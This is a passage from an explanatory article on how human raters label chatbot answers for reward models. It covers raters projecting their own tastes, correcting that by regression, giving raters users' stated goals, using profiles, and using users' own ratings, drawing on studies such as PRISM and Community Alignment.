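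Pandita and colleagues suggest that developers with a limited budget could use independents to approximate the views of both parties. But they also caution that some insults are coded so that only the people they target will notice them. A match of 0.35 also seems low for a replacement.

The last two columns partly explain why the matches are so low. An independent predicting Republicans matched an individual Republican about as well (0.16) as another Republican did (0.14). Republicans differ so much from one another that even someone who understood the typical Republican perfectly could predict little about any one of them. Preference labeling usually involves predicting what one user wants, so a rater who knows only the user's group may not be able to do much better.

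### Testing for excess projection

To test whether raters project too much, a developer can check whether a rater's own rating helps predict the user's rating once the rater's prediction is taken into account. This is a better test than the correlation between raters' predictions and their own preferences, because a high correlation doesn't prove that they project too much, as Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples showed.

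The developer needs some items with first-party ratings. Writing *u* for the user's rating, *p* for the rater's prediction and *s* for her own rating, the regression is:

u = α + βp + γs + error

If γ is negative, users tend to rate an answer lower than the rater's prediction implies when she likes it and higher when she dislikes it, so she has relied too much on her own taste. If γ is zero, her own rating adds no information to her prediction, so she has used it efficiently. If γ is positive, she should have projected more, as most of Hoch's subjects should have.

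In the projection model, a rater might give her own taste a weight of 0.43 when 0.22 would be best, but weigh the evidence correctly and make no random errors. Her γ would then be about −0.21, which equals her excess projection with the sign reversed.

Random errors in a rater's predictions can hide the excess. If about 21% of the variance of her predictions were noise, the same rater would have a γ of zero and a β of about 0.65. A γ of zero is therefore reassuring only if β is close to 1. When β is well below 1, the developer should also correlate the rater's own ratings with her errors, as Krueger and Clement did with their students. Random noise in her predictions doesn't distort this check, which would still show the excess here.

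If raters choose between two answers instead of giving ratings, the developer can use a logistic regression to predict the user's choice. The regression can separate the two influences only if raters sometimes predict that the user will choose the answer they themselves like less. If they never do, their two labels are identical and the second adds no information.

### Correcting a prediction

The same regression can also correct later predictions. Suppose a developer fits it to ratings on a seven-point scale and gets:

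u = 1.0 + 1.1p − 0.3s

(These numbers are invented.) For a prediction of 5, the corrected value depends on the rater's own rating:

- If her own rating was 7, it is 1.0 + 5.5 − 2.1 = 4.4.
- If her own rating was 3, it is 1.0 + 5.5 − 0.9 = 5.6.

The correction can change which answer is labeled as better. Suppose the rater predicts that the user will rate the six-paragraph explanation 5.5 and the one-line formula 5, while her own ratings are 7 and 3. The corrected values are about 4.9 for the explanation and 5.6 for the formula, so the training label switches to the formula. With this fit, the label switches whenever the rater prefers the same answer she predicts the user will prefer and the gap between her own ratings is more than about 3.7 times the gap she predicts for the user.

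### Limits of the correction

The fit needs first-party ratings. Under the projection model's assumptions, a developer would need about 160 for an 80% chance of detecting a γ of −0.21. Collecting that many seems manageable for a whole pool of raters but difficult for each rater separately. However, in a single fit for the whole pool, raters who project too much and raters who project too little can cancel out and leave a γ near zero. A multilevel regression is a reasonable compromise because it estimates a coefficient for each rater but pulls it towards the pool's average when there are few ratings.

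A fitted correction may also not transfer to new users, whose tastes may be closer to the raters' own or further from them. Users who leave ratings, for example, may have different tastes from those who don't. The coefficients may also be wrong if a developer fits them while raters see only a question and later shows raters whole conversations. They could fail on a new subject too. In the data from Weerasooriya and colleagues, agreement between Republicans' and independents' own answers was 0.36 on abortion comments and −0.03 on gun comments.

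The correction also has smaller problems. The example equation turns a prediction of 7 into 8.4 when the rater's own rating is 1, so the developer has to cap corrected values at the top of the scale. Raters who know about the correction can also manipulate it by misreporting their own taste, which nobody can check.

### Unstable own ratings

The regression assumes that *s* measures a taste the rater really has. If she would have given a different number an hour later, part of *s* is momentary, and this usually pulls γ towards zero. If half the variation in her recorded ratings were momentary, the rater whose γ should be −0.21 would get only about −0.07, and the developer would conclude that she projects only slightly too much.

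A rater's passing reaction can affect both her own rating and her prediction of the user's, and asking for both together captures that reaction. Asking on different days reduces the influence of one answer on the other, but if she gives her own rating on the later day, it may no longer reflect the preference she projected onto the user.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure how unstable ratings are. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They looked for pairs of very similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

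By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs, with the same cutoffs for similarity and score difference, 55% were inconsistent. These figures probably overstate the instability. The person had rated the same reply to the same prompt in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the others, people may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other.

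The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words. Annotators' scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

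Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same reply from the same model very different scores. One person rated a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These are interpretations, and the counts don't show how common either problem is because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases.

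### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping the least consistent raters can change the labels in ways that have little to do with accuracy. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a type of harm, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the rest. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the two groups as the shift caused by filtering, but if the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

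The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt to see how filtering affects majority verdicts. They report that using only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts 17 such prompts, which would be 18.6% of only about 91, and does not explain the discrepancy. Using only the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for 11 prompts. Some verdicts would change with any random half of the annotators, so a comparison with random halves would show how many of these changes are due to inconsistency.

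The more consistent annotators weren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates almost every prompt about violence close to 100 has little room to vary, so she will look consistent whether or not she is right. This may partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say the question of whether filtering improves the reward model is still open.

Pandita and colleagues tried a different filter on the political comments, removing the 25 raters who agreed least with the others. The match between groups' most popular predicted and actual answers rose for all six combinations, by about 0.05 on average. But selecting raters for agreement will tend to raise agreement, and the filter also removed some of the people whose own answers served as the standard. If applied to preference labels, it could discard a rater who is unusually good at predicting users.

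Repeating some items would help a developer measure instability without removing any raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of her items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. If the two sets of ratings of the raters' own preferences correlate at 0.5, about half the variation is momentary. A regression that allows for measurement error can then recover most of the γ that this noise had hidden, provided the momentary reactions didn't also affect the predictions.

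## Giving raters the user's stated goals

Showing a rater the user's goal can give her new information about the user, which a regression can't do even if it removes excess projection from her prediction. The goal may be what the user wants to do with the answer, a fact about the user's situation, or a preference about the answer's form. In the projection model, with tastes again correlating at 0.4, the rater has a 76% chance of picking the answer the user prefers. A goal that cuts the noise variance of the evidence from 1 to 0.25 raises that chance to 86%, assuming she weights the new evidence correctly.

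### From a goal to a label

The protocol has four steps:

1. The developer obtains the goal, ideally by asking the user before she sees any answers. If she writes it afterwards, she may simply describe whatever her favorite answer happened to offer.
2. The developer breaks the goal into requirements and shows them to the rater beside the question and both answers.
3. The rater marks whether each answer meets each requirement.
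4. The rater makes an overall choice.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) illustrates the idea with the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness might satisfy many people, but not someone with high blood pressure. A rater who sees only the question can't tell which kind of person asked it, so the researchers add a follow-up question, "Do you have hypertension?", and the reply, "Yes."

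Suppose this user also says that she wants a short answer in plain language. Answer 1 praises antioxidants and alertness in three simple sentences. Answer 2 takes four paragraphs, also in simple language, to explain that caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours and that she could measure hers before and after a cup. The rater's checks would look like this:

| Requirement | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
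|---|---|---|
| Takes her hypertension into account | No | Yes |
| Is short | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | Yes | Yes |

Each answer meets two requirements, so the rater can't choose between them by counting. She should choose answer 2, because a short answer is of little use to the user if it ignores his or her blood pressure. A rater who likes coffee and brevity and hadn't seen the goal could have chosen answer 1 with no reason to think that choice was wrong.

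Projection can also return at step 4. If the answers had differed only in length and warmth, the rater would have had to guess which mattered more to the user, and the easiest way to guess would have been to go by her own taste. A developer can reduce this problem by asking users to rank their requirements and by wording the last question as a prediction ("Which would this user prefer?"). Malaviya and colleagues asked their evaluators for an overall preference after the checks and let them decide how to weigh the requirements.

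### Where the goal comes from

Asking users to state their goals takes up their time, and most existing datasets contain questions from people who can no longer be contacted. So developers have also used substitutes for goals stated in users' own words.

| Source | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes it | "I have hypertension. Can I keep drinking coffee?" | She leaves out something she takes for granted |
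| A person or model infers it from the conversation | She mentioned blood-pressure tablets earlier | The inference is wrong |
| A model invents it | The model decides that she has hypertension | No real user has this goal |
| A profile stands in for it | Woman, 67, retired | It reveals little about this question and invites stereotypes |

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) compared a user's own words with a model's inference in *Context Does Matter*. They used 40 conversations from ReDial, a dataset in which one person asks another for film recommendations. Three crowd workers judged whether a response was relevant to the user's request. Three judged how useful it was to her on a three-point scale, and they also saw her next message.

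The researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation the crowd workers saw. In some conditions they replaced it with the user's first request, which they found by searching for phrases such as "looking for", or with text GPT-4 wrote about the conversation. The table gives the crowd workers' agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| What crowd workers saw of the earlier conversation | Relevance | Usefulness |
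|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's own first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

When crowd workers saw the whole conversation, they agreed more about relevance but less about usefulness. Siro and colleagues think the extra history sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already seen, and she might then say she would watch it. One worker could count that suggestion as a success and another as a failure.

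The user's own request gave the highest agreement on both questions and took much less time to read than the conversation. GPT-4's version of her goal gave the lowest agreement. But with so few conversations, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. ReDial suits this method unusually well because its users tend to want the same kind of film throughout. If a user started by asking for a comedy and ended up wanting a documentary, raters would need a more recent statement of her goal, which Siro and colleagues suggest using a model to write.

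They also acknowledge that they had no ratings from the users, so they could measure whether raters agreed with each other but not whether they judged the user correctly. Crowd workers who saw none of the earlier conversation and those who saw all of it gave the same usefulness verdict for only 15% of responses, fewer than random guessing on a three-point scale would produce. At least one group must have misjudged the user on the other 85%, even though agreement within each group was moderate to good.

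### Agreement about invented goals

Malaviya and colleagues tested the full procedure on a larger scale, using invented goals. They began with 3,580 questions from five datasets for testing language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each flagged questions as needing more context and wrote follow-up questions with several possible replies. All three models flagged 1,881 of the original questions. For each of these, the researchers took one model's follow-up questions and kept those that all three models rated as important, about nine on average. GPT-4o then picked one reply to each follow-up question so that the replies together described a single consistent person.

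To check the results, 251 people reviewed the context for 154 of the questions. By majority vote, they considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of replies realistic.

The researchers then compared three settings. In the first, neither the models writing the answers nor the evaluators judging them received any context. In the second, only the evaluators received it. In the third, both did. In every setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 questions for three pairs of models, which made 2,700 ratings in total.

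Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of evaluators who gave the most common verdict. They say agreement among human evaluators rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points, although the individual gains in their results range from 2.7 to 8.7 points. Only the largest of these gains was statistically significant, and it came from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B when both the models and the evaluators saw the context. Agreement among language models acting as evaluators rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all of those gains were significant.

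Human agreement was low, ranging from 66% to 76%. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure if they never declared a tie, and 63% if they used all three options equally, so people may have agreed only slightly more than chance, even with context. The paper reports higher agreement, between 77% and 83%, where the two answers met different numbers of requirements. But the no-context figures it gives for comparison are identical to those for the model evaluators, so it is unclear whether the higher figures describe people.

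Context also changed which model won. The table shows the percentage of questions on which most human evaluators preferred each model. The rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 / 49 | 59 / 38 | 39 / 54 |
| Evaluators only | 41 / 51 | 46 / 36 | 37 / 50 |
| Models and evaluators | 53 / 33 | 56 / 24 | 49 / 34 |

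When people judged the original answers with the context beside them, the winner stayed the same in all three pairs. The winner changed in two pairs, but only when the models had also seen the context and written new answers. With model evaluators, context alone reversed all three rankings. The researchers suggest that model evaluators check explicitly whether an answer fulfills each requirement and so magnify small differences. Giving raters the user's goals may therefore change human labels less than it changes a model's labels.

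With the context, evaluators cited surface features such as style and length as reasons less often, by 5 to 7 points, according to GPT-4o's classification of their written explanations. This is encouraging because raters are likely to project their own taste in style.

None of these results measure accuracy, because GPT-4o decided who had hypertension and there was no user to say which answer she preferred. Raters who share a list of requirements look for the same things, so they should agree more often whether or not the list is right.

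Measuring accuracy would require real users to reply to the follow-up questions and then choose between the two answers. The developer could show the users' replies to a random half of the raters. If seeing the goals raised raters' agreement with users' choices from 76% to 86%, as in the projection model, about 240 comparisons in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Stated wishes and surrogates' predictions

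Health researchers have run trials of this kind. When a patient is too ill to make decisions, a relative or friend often has to act as a surrogate and decide what treatment the patient would have wanted. Many countries encourage people to write an advance directive, a document that records their wishes, partly to help the surrogate decide correctly.

Researchers usually test surrogates with imaginary illnesses, because they can't ask an unconscious patient. They might describe a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma, ask the patient whether she would want a ventilator, and separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to *Research Advance Directives*, a systematic review found that surrogates were wrong about a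 third of the time, and a study by Marks and Arkes found that 62.5% of surrogates gave judgments that reflected their own wishes for the patient. Raters who project their own tastes onto users make a similar mistake.

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether written wishes help. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates these patients had chosen, of whom 62% were spouses and 29% were children. Surrogates predicted the patient's preferences for four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of five conditions:

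- The surrogate predicted without any directive.
- The surrogate first read a directive about specific illness scenarios.
- The surrogate read that directive and discussed it with the patient.
- The surrogate first read a directive about the patient's general values.
- The surrogate read that directive and discussed it with the patient.

None of the directives or discussions significantly improved surrogates' accuracy for any scenario or treatment. But when the patient had not written a directive before the study, discussion made surrogates feel that they understood the patient better and made both people more comfortable. Raters given a user's goal might also feel that they understand her better without predicting her choices any better, so a developer shouldn't judge the protocol by asking raters whether the goals helped.

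Smaller trials are consistent with this result. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes one by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto, in which 30 older women discussed their values with their surrogates and 30 did not. Agreement was not significantly higher with discussion in 27 of 30 medical situations. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* reports a trial in a Portuguese palliative care service, where physicians led a discussion of the patient's directive with the patient and caregiver. Agreement rose on 8 of 12 questions after the discussion, compared with 3 of 12 in the control group. The difference was not significant, but with 58 pairs the trial could have missed a useful improvement.

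In the experiment by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, asking a partner helped, but only with the statements people had asked about. A surrogate, however, has to infer from a wish such as avoiding a long dependence on machines whether the patient would want antibiotics after a stroke, and two reasonable people could disagree. A rater faces the same kind of problem when a user writes that she wants to "understand the basics" and neither answer is obviously more basic.

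There is also reason to expect goals to help raters more than directives helped surrogates. A husband of forty years may already know most of what his wife would write, while a rater may know nothing about the user except her question. A goal can also bear much more directly on the decision than a directive does. If the user says she has hypertension and only one answer mentions blood pressure, the rater has little left to work out. The medical trials are still a reason to test goals before relying on them, and to keep them specific.

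### Incomplete and wrong goals

A user who states her goal honestly may still leave out the detail that determines which of two answers is better for her. The woman with the broken spreadsheet formula might say that she needs it to work by noon, but not that she uses an old version of the program in which one of the two suggested formulas would fail. A rater who checks only her stated requirements would miss the problem.

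Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied what happens when simulated users leave things out of their requests. A language model played 44 invented people with different ages, incomes and skills. It was given 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or comparing travel options, and rewrote each task as that person might ask for it. Nine AI agents then tried to complete the tasks in a web browser, seeing only what the simulated user wrote, including replies to the agents' questions.

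Average task completion, the share of the original requirements that an agent met, fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the rewritten ones. In 17% of the cases where an agent did worse, the only lost requirements were ones the simulated user never mentioned. That share was 23% for simulated older people and 6% for simulated experts. But in 60% of cases, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong, so fuller requests would not have fixed most of the losses.

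A list of requirements can also misstate what the user wants. One simulated older user who was hiring a freelancer asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. The agent stopped before sending it. The automatic check counted this as a failure because the original task was to send the offer, but the user gave the agent 5 out of 5. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11% of the cases in which agents lost points. A rater working from the original requirements would have made the same mistake as the automatic check.

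The projection model gives a rough idea of how many wrong goals a developer can tolerate. Suppose a correct goal has noise variance 0.25 and the rater gives it the best weight, 0.77. Her error is then 0.19. If the goal actually belongs to an unrelated person and she trusts it just as much, her error is 1.68. Her average error across many items is:

average error = 0.19 × (1 − *w*) + 1.68 × *w*

where *w* is the share of wrong goals. With only rough evidence from the conversation, her error would be 0.46. She is therefore better off without the goals once about 18% of them are wrong. A sensible rater would trust the goals less if she knew how many were wrong, but she can't tell this from the goals themselves.

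A developer can limit the damage by telling raters whether the user wrote each goal or a model inferred it, since goals the user wrote deserve more trust. The developer can also let raters mark a goal as contradicted by the conversation. When several raters do this for the same item, the developer can discard the goal and collect a label without it.

Asking users more questions helps only if the questions are about what the users left out. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the agents asked 609 questions, and 24% of them were about an omitted requirement. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to ask at least one question before acting, its task completion on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

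These figures shouldn't be read as estimates for real people, because the same language model determined both what an older person would forget to mention and how satisfied that person was. Li and colleagues warn that the personas may contain stereotypes and that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

### Predicting choices from a profile

Profiles are easier to collect than goals because a developer can ask each user once and reuse the replies for every question. But a profile that wasn't written for a particular question is often irrelevant to it. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this "persona sparsity" and point out that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about her favorite drinks.

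They tested whether language models could use profiles to predict which of two options real people chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4, the best model overall, was right 73% of the time on PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also used. It was right 64% of the time on OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and 59% on a dataset of reactions to upsetting news articles.

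People did little better than GPT-4. Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers 300 of the OpinionQA items, along with the respondents' profiles, and asked them to predict each respondent's answer. The majority vote of three workers was right on 190 items, and GPT-4 was right on 187. Nobody made the same predictions without a profile, so we can't tell whether the profiles helped the workers, though this is still one of the more direct tests of what profiles can do for human raters.

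A further experiment provides such a comparison for GPT-4. The researchers gave the model the full profile, three important features, or only the least important feature. The percentages below combine the paper's counts for confident and unconfident predictions.

| What GPT-4 knew about the person | Chatbot ratings (PRISM) | Opinion surveys (OpinionQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 73% | 63% |
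| Three important features | 71% | 61% |
| Least important feature only | 73% | 59% |

GPT-4 predicted chatbot ratings just as well from one nearly useless fact as from the full profile. Its 73% accuracy therefore seems to come from predicting which answers most people like, with very little use of information about the individual. On the same data, Command R+ gained about 5 points from the full profile. The full profile also improved GPT-4's predictions of opinions, where age and politics plausibly matter more, by about 5 points.

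Dong and colleagues also asked the models to rate their certainty out of 100. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time when it rated its certainty at 80 or above, but only about an eighth of the items got such a rating. Its confident predictions were also right 88% of the time when it had only the least important feature. GPT-4 was probably confident about pairs in which one answer was better for almost anyone, where projection does the least harm.

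A person's earlier choices may predict her preferences better than her age or job. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and explain their decisions afterwards. Language models then tried to predict each annotator's other verdicts (the first answer, the second, or neutral). Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the annotator's past decisions with her explanations raised its accuracy from 48% to 58% for harmlessness and from 50% to 56% for helpfulness.

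Part of that gain is specific to the individual. Examples from the annotator being predicted gave predictions 3 to 4 points more accurate than examples from other annotators, averaged over all the models and settings that He and colleagues tried. Adding the explanations also helped more than adding records of how people clicked through the task, which often made predictions worse. But the method did not significantly beat always guessing each annotator's most common verdict. The annotators were also judging other people's conversations, and it is unclear how well users' reasons for liking one answer would carry over to their next question.

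Profiles can also make labels worse when raters fill the gaps with stereotypes. A rater who reads "72, retired" may mark down a technical explanation of blood pressure, even though the user is a retired cardiologist who would have preferred it. If raters share the stereotype, it distorts a reward model just as a shared taste does.

Li and colleagues saw a related pattern when they gave GPT-6 Astra the simulated users' profiles. It wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older users. Its completion of information tasks fell by 0.03 on average and by 0.07 for older users. Its completion of tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, rose by 0.03, which could be chance. Some of the simulated users may have wanted shorter answers, since their profiles covered reading preferences, but the shorter answers may also have left out information that the task required.

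If a developer has only a profile of the user, it seems safer to show raters only the parts relevant to the question. For a question about coffee, the user's hypertension is relevant, while their age and occupation mostly give raters something to speculate about.

### Ratings that the user's words do not determine

Even a complete and accurate goal doesn't determine the rating a user will give. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, users gave the top rating to only 63% of the rewritten requests that agents completed in full, compared with 84% for the original instructions. A study of baseball fans shows that real people's words don't determine their ratings either.

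Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, used 9,961 surveys that fans completed after games of five Major League Baseball teams. Each fan rated the experience from 0 to 10 and wrote about it. A language model read only the text and predicted the rating. The authors work for Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the predictions.

The best combination of model and instructions predicted the exact rating 39% of the time and came within one point 69% of the time. But fans tended to give high ratings, so always guessing 9 would have come within one point about 65% of the time. Average error is a fairer measure, and the model's was 1.2 points, compared with about 1.9 for the best constant guess.

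When the model missed by two points or more, its prediction was too low 86% of the time. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but that a vendor had been very unpleasant. The model predicted a 4, but the fan gave an 8. The fan had mentioned both the win and the vendor but hadn't said how much each mattered.

Changing the instructions or switching between the more capable models shifted the share of predictions within one point by only about 2 percentage points. The kind of text mattered far more. The best setup came within one point 86% of the time when fans used only positive words and 44% of the time when they used only negative ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that some of the error can't be removed because the text lacks the necessary information. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned to overreact to complaints, and their data can't fully separate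 the two explanations. A better model might therefore be somewhat more accurate than theirs.

In general, if a rater has to predict a number, her average squared error can't be smaller than:

smallest possible error = average of Var(user's rating | everything the rater sees)

Users who look identical to the rater may still rate the same response differently. Showing the rater a user's requirement reduces this variation if it separates these users, but not if it repeats what the rater already knows.

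A stated goal probably leaves more of this variation unexplained than the fans' comments did, because the fans were explaining an experience they had already had, while users write their goals before they see an answer. Suppose two users ask whether coffee is good for them, and both say they have hypertension and want a short answer. One gives the four-paragraph answer a 2 because it is too long, and the other gives it a 4 because it is correct. A rater who sees the same words from both users has to predict the same rating for both, and her best prediction, a 3, is off by a point each time.

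## Checking and correcting raters with users' own ratings

When a user rates the answer to her own question, nobody has to guess what she wanted, so projection can't affect the label. A developer with enough of these first-party ratings could train a reward model on them and do without raters. Most developers can't get enough, but they can use even a small collection to find out which raters predict users well and to correct the raters' overall results.

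### People who rate answers to their own questions

PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined for inconsistency, is a large public example. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Each participant answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, and then held about six conversations, two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial.

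Up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message, and the participant rated both.

This produced 68,371 ratings. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so the ratings cost about £16,000 in pay, or 23p each. First-party ratings can therefore be cheap when people write their questions on the spot. But someone who asks about abortion because the instructions called for a controversial topic doesn't need the answer the way the woman with the broken spreadsheet formula does. The researchers also told the models to limit answers to 50 words, so PRISM provides little evidence about who likes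 six-paragraph explanations.

Three of the results suggest that first-party ratings are hard to replace. The reasons participants gave for choosing a model were only weakly correlated with what they had called important in the survey, so asking people in advance what they value is a poor substitute for showing them answers. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which answers they preferred. And the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared beside three others picked at random, so raters who knew exactly what most people like would still be wrong about many users.

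In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe Community Alignment, a larger dataset they collected at Meta in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the annotator picked a favorite from four answers. Only some of these choices are first-party ratings, because annotators started with preset prompts and asked their own questions later.

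| Who wrote the message | What the annotator's choice records |
|---|---|
| The researchers, as a preset opening prompt | Her own preference about an answer to someone else's question |
| The annotator, following up on a preset prompt | A rating of an answer to her own message, on a topic she didn't choose |
| The annotator, in a conversation she started | A first-party rating |

The preset prompts let many people judge the same answers, with at least 10 annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers had a language model add details to make these prompts realistic. One example was a request to draft a culture statement for a luxury hair salon chain. An annotator who has never run a salon can say which draft she likes, but not which one the owner would use. The instructions also told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value.

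A developer who wants first-party ratings should therefore separate the three kinds of choice before training on them. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, so roughly three-fifths of her choices came after the opening message, when she was always responding to an answer to her own writing. Pooling all three kinds would bring annotators' tastes about other people's questions back into the labels.

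Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people using only preset prompts, and they acknowledge that people might judge answers to their own prompts by different criteria. Community Alignment could help test this because it contains the same people's choices on both kinds of prompt. For example, if annotators prefer long answers when the prompt is preset but short ones when they wrote it themselves, own-preference labels will make an assistant too wordy.

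### What first-party ratings miss

Users can rate only the answers they see. A grieving user who would have liked an answer that drew on her faith can't show that preference if every answer she sees is secular. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to produce answers with similar values, even when a developer samples several. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that expressed traditional values, such as religious faith or deference to authority. The share rose to 60% when the researchers told a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

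Users' ratings are also limited by their expertise, because people often ask about things they don't understand. The spreadsheet user can paste in the formula and see whether it works. The user with hypertension can tell whether an answer about coffee is clear, but she may not notice that it misstates how caffeine affects blood pressure. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests when they lack information. Ratings based on immediate approval can also reward flattery. Users' own ratings are therefore better evidence about tone, length and level of detail than about whether an answer is correct.

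Collecting real questions also raises privacy problems, since people ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes and checked the conversations for personal details, but they say some risk remains. Community Alignment's annotators were told to leave out anything that could identify them. These precautions are sensible, but they may also discourage the questions in which personal circumstances matter most, and outside raters would probably have the most trouble with those questions.

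Raters may not resemble the product's users. In Community Alignment, annotators over 55 struggled so much with the software that they needed help by video call, 69% of the annotators in India were men, and everyone needed to know some English. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

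Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a limited group decides for everyone. They had random groups of American participants each choose the model their members rated highest on average, then checked how the wider sample had rated that model. Smaller groups chose worse models more often. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the sample as a whole but did less well among non-white participants, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

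In a commercial product, very few users rate anything. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. At that rate, a developer would need about 600,000 sessions to collect 1,000 dislikes. The users who do leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. If 70% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating, only 44% of the ratings will be positive.

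Developers can collect more evidence by inferring dissatisfaction from what users do next. In the same sessions, Hong, Zeng and colleagues found 10,337 cases where a user repeated a message, 4,773 where a user rephrased one, and 756 where a user replied too quickly to have read the answer properly. These signals are far more common than dislikes but harder to interpret. A user may rephrase her question because the answer was bad, or because it helped her see what she wanted to know.

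### How consistent users are

Even a rater who understood a user perfectly couldn't predict every choice, because users don't always choose the same way twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. The researchers paid 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a model had written one answer using stored facts about the person and the other without them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

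| Strength of the first preference | Chose the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

How far this limits a rater's accuracy depends on which choices are unstable. One possibility is that every pair is equally uncertain. If a user picks her usual favorite with probability *p*, independently each time, then:

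P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when *p* is 0.8, so a rater who knew every user's usual favorite would match 80% of single choices. Users might instead have a firm favorite in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest. They would again repeat themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible rater would match only 68% of single choices. Mixtures of these two patterns give limits between 68% and 80%.

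These limits are rough. With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons. A participant who called the answers "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons or no longer cared about the question. But the researchers used a model to select pairs that differed substantially, and people might be less consistent about ordinary pairs.

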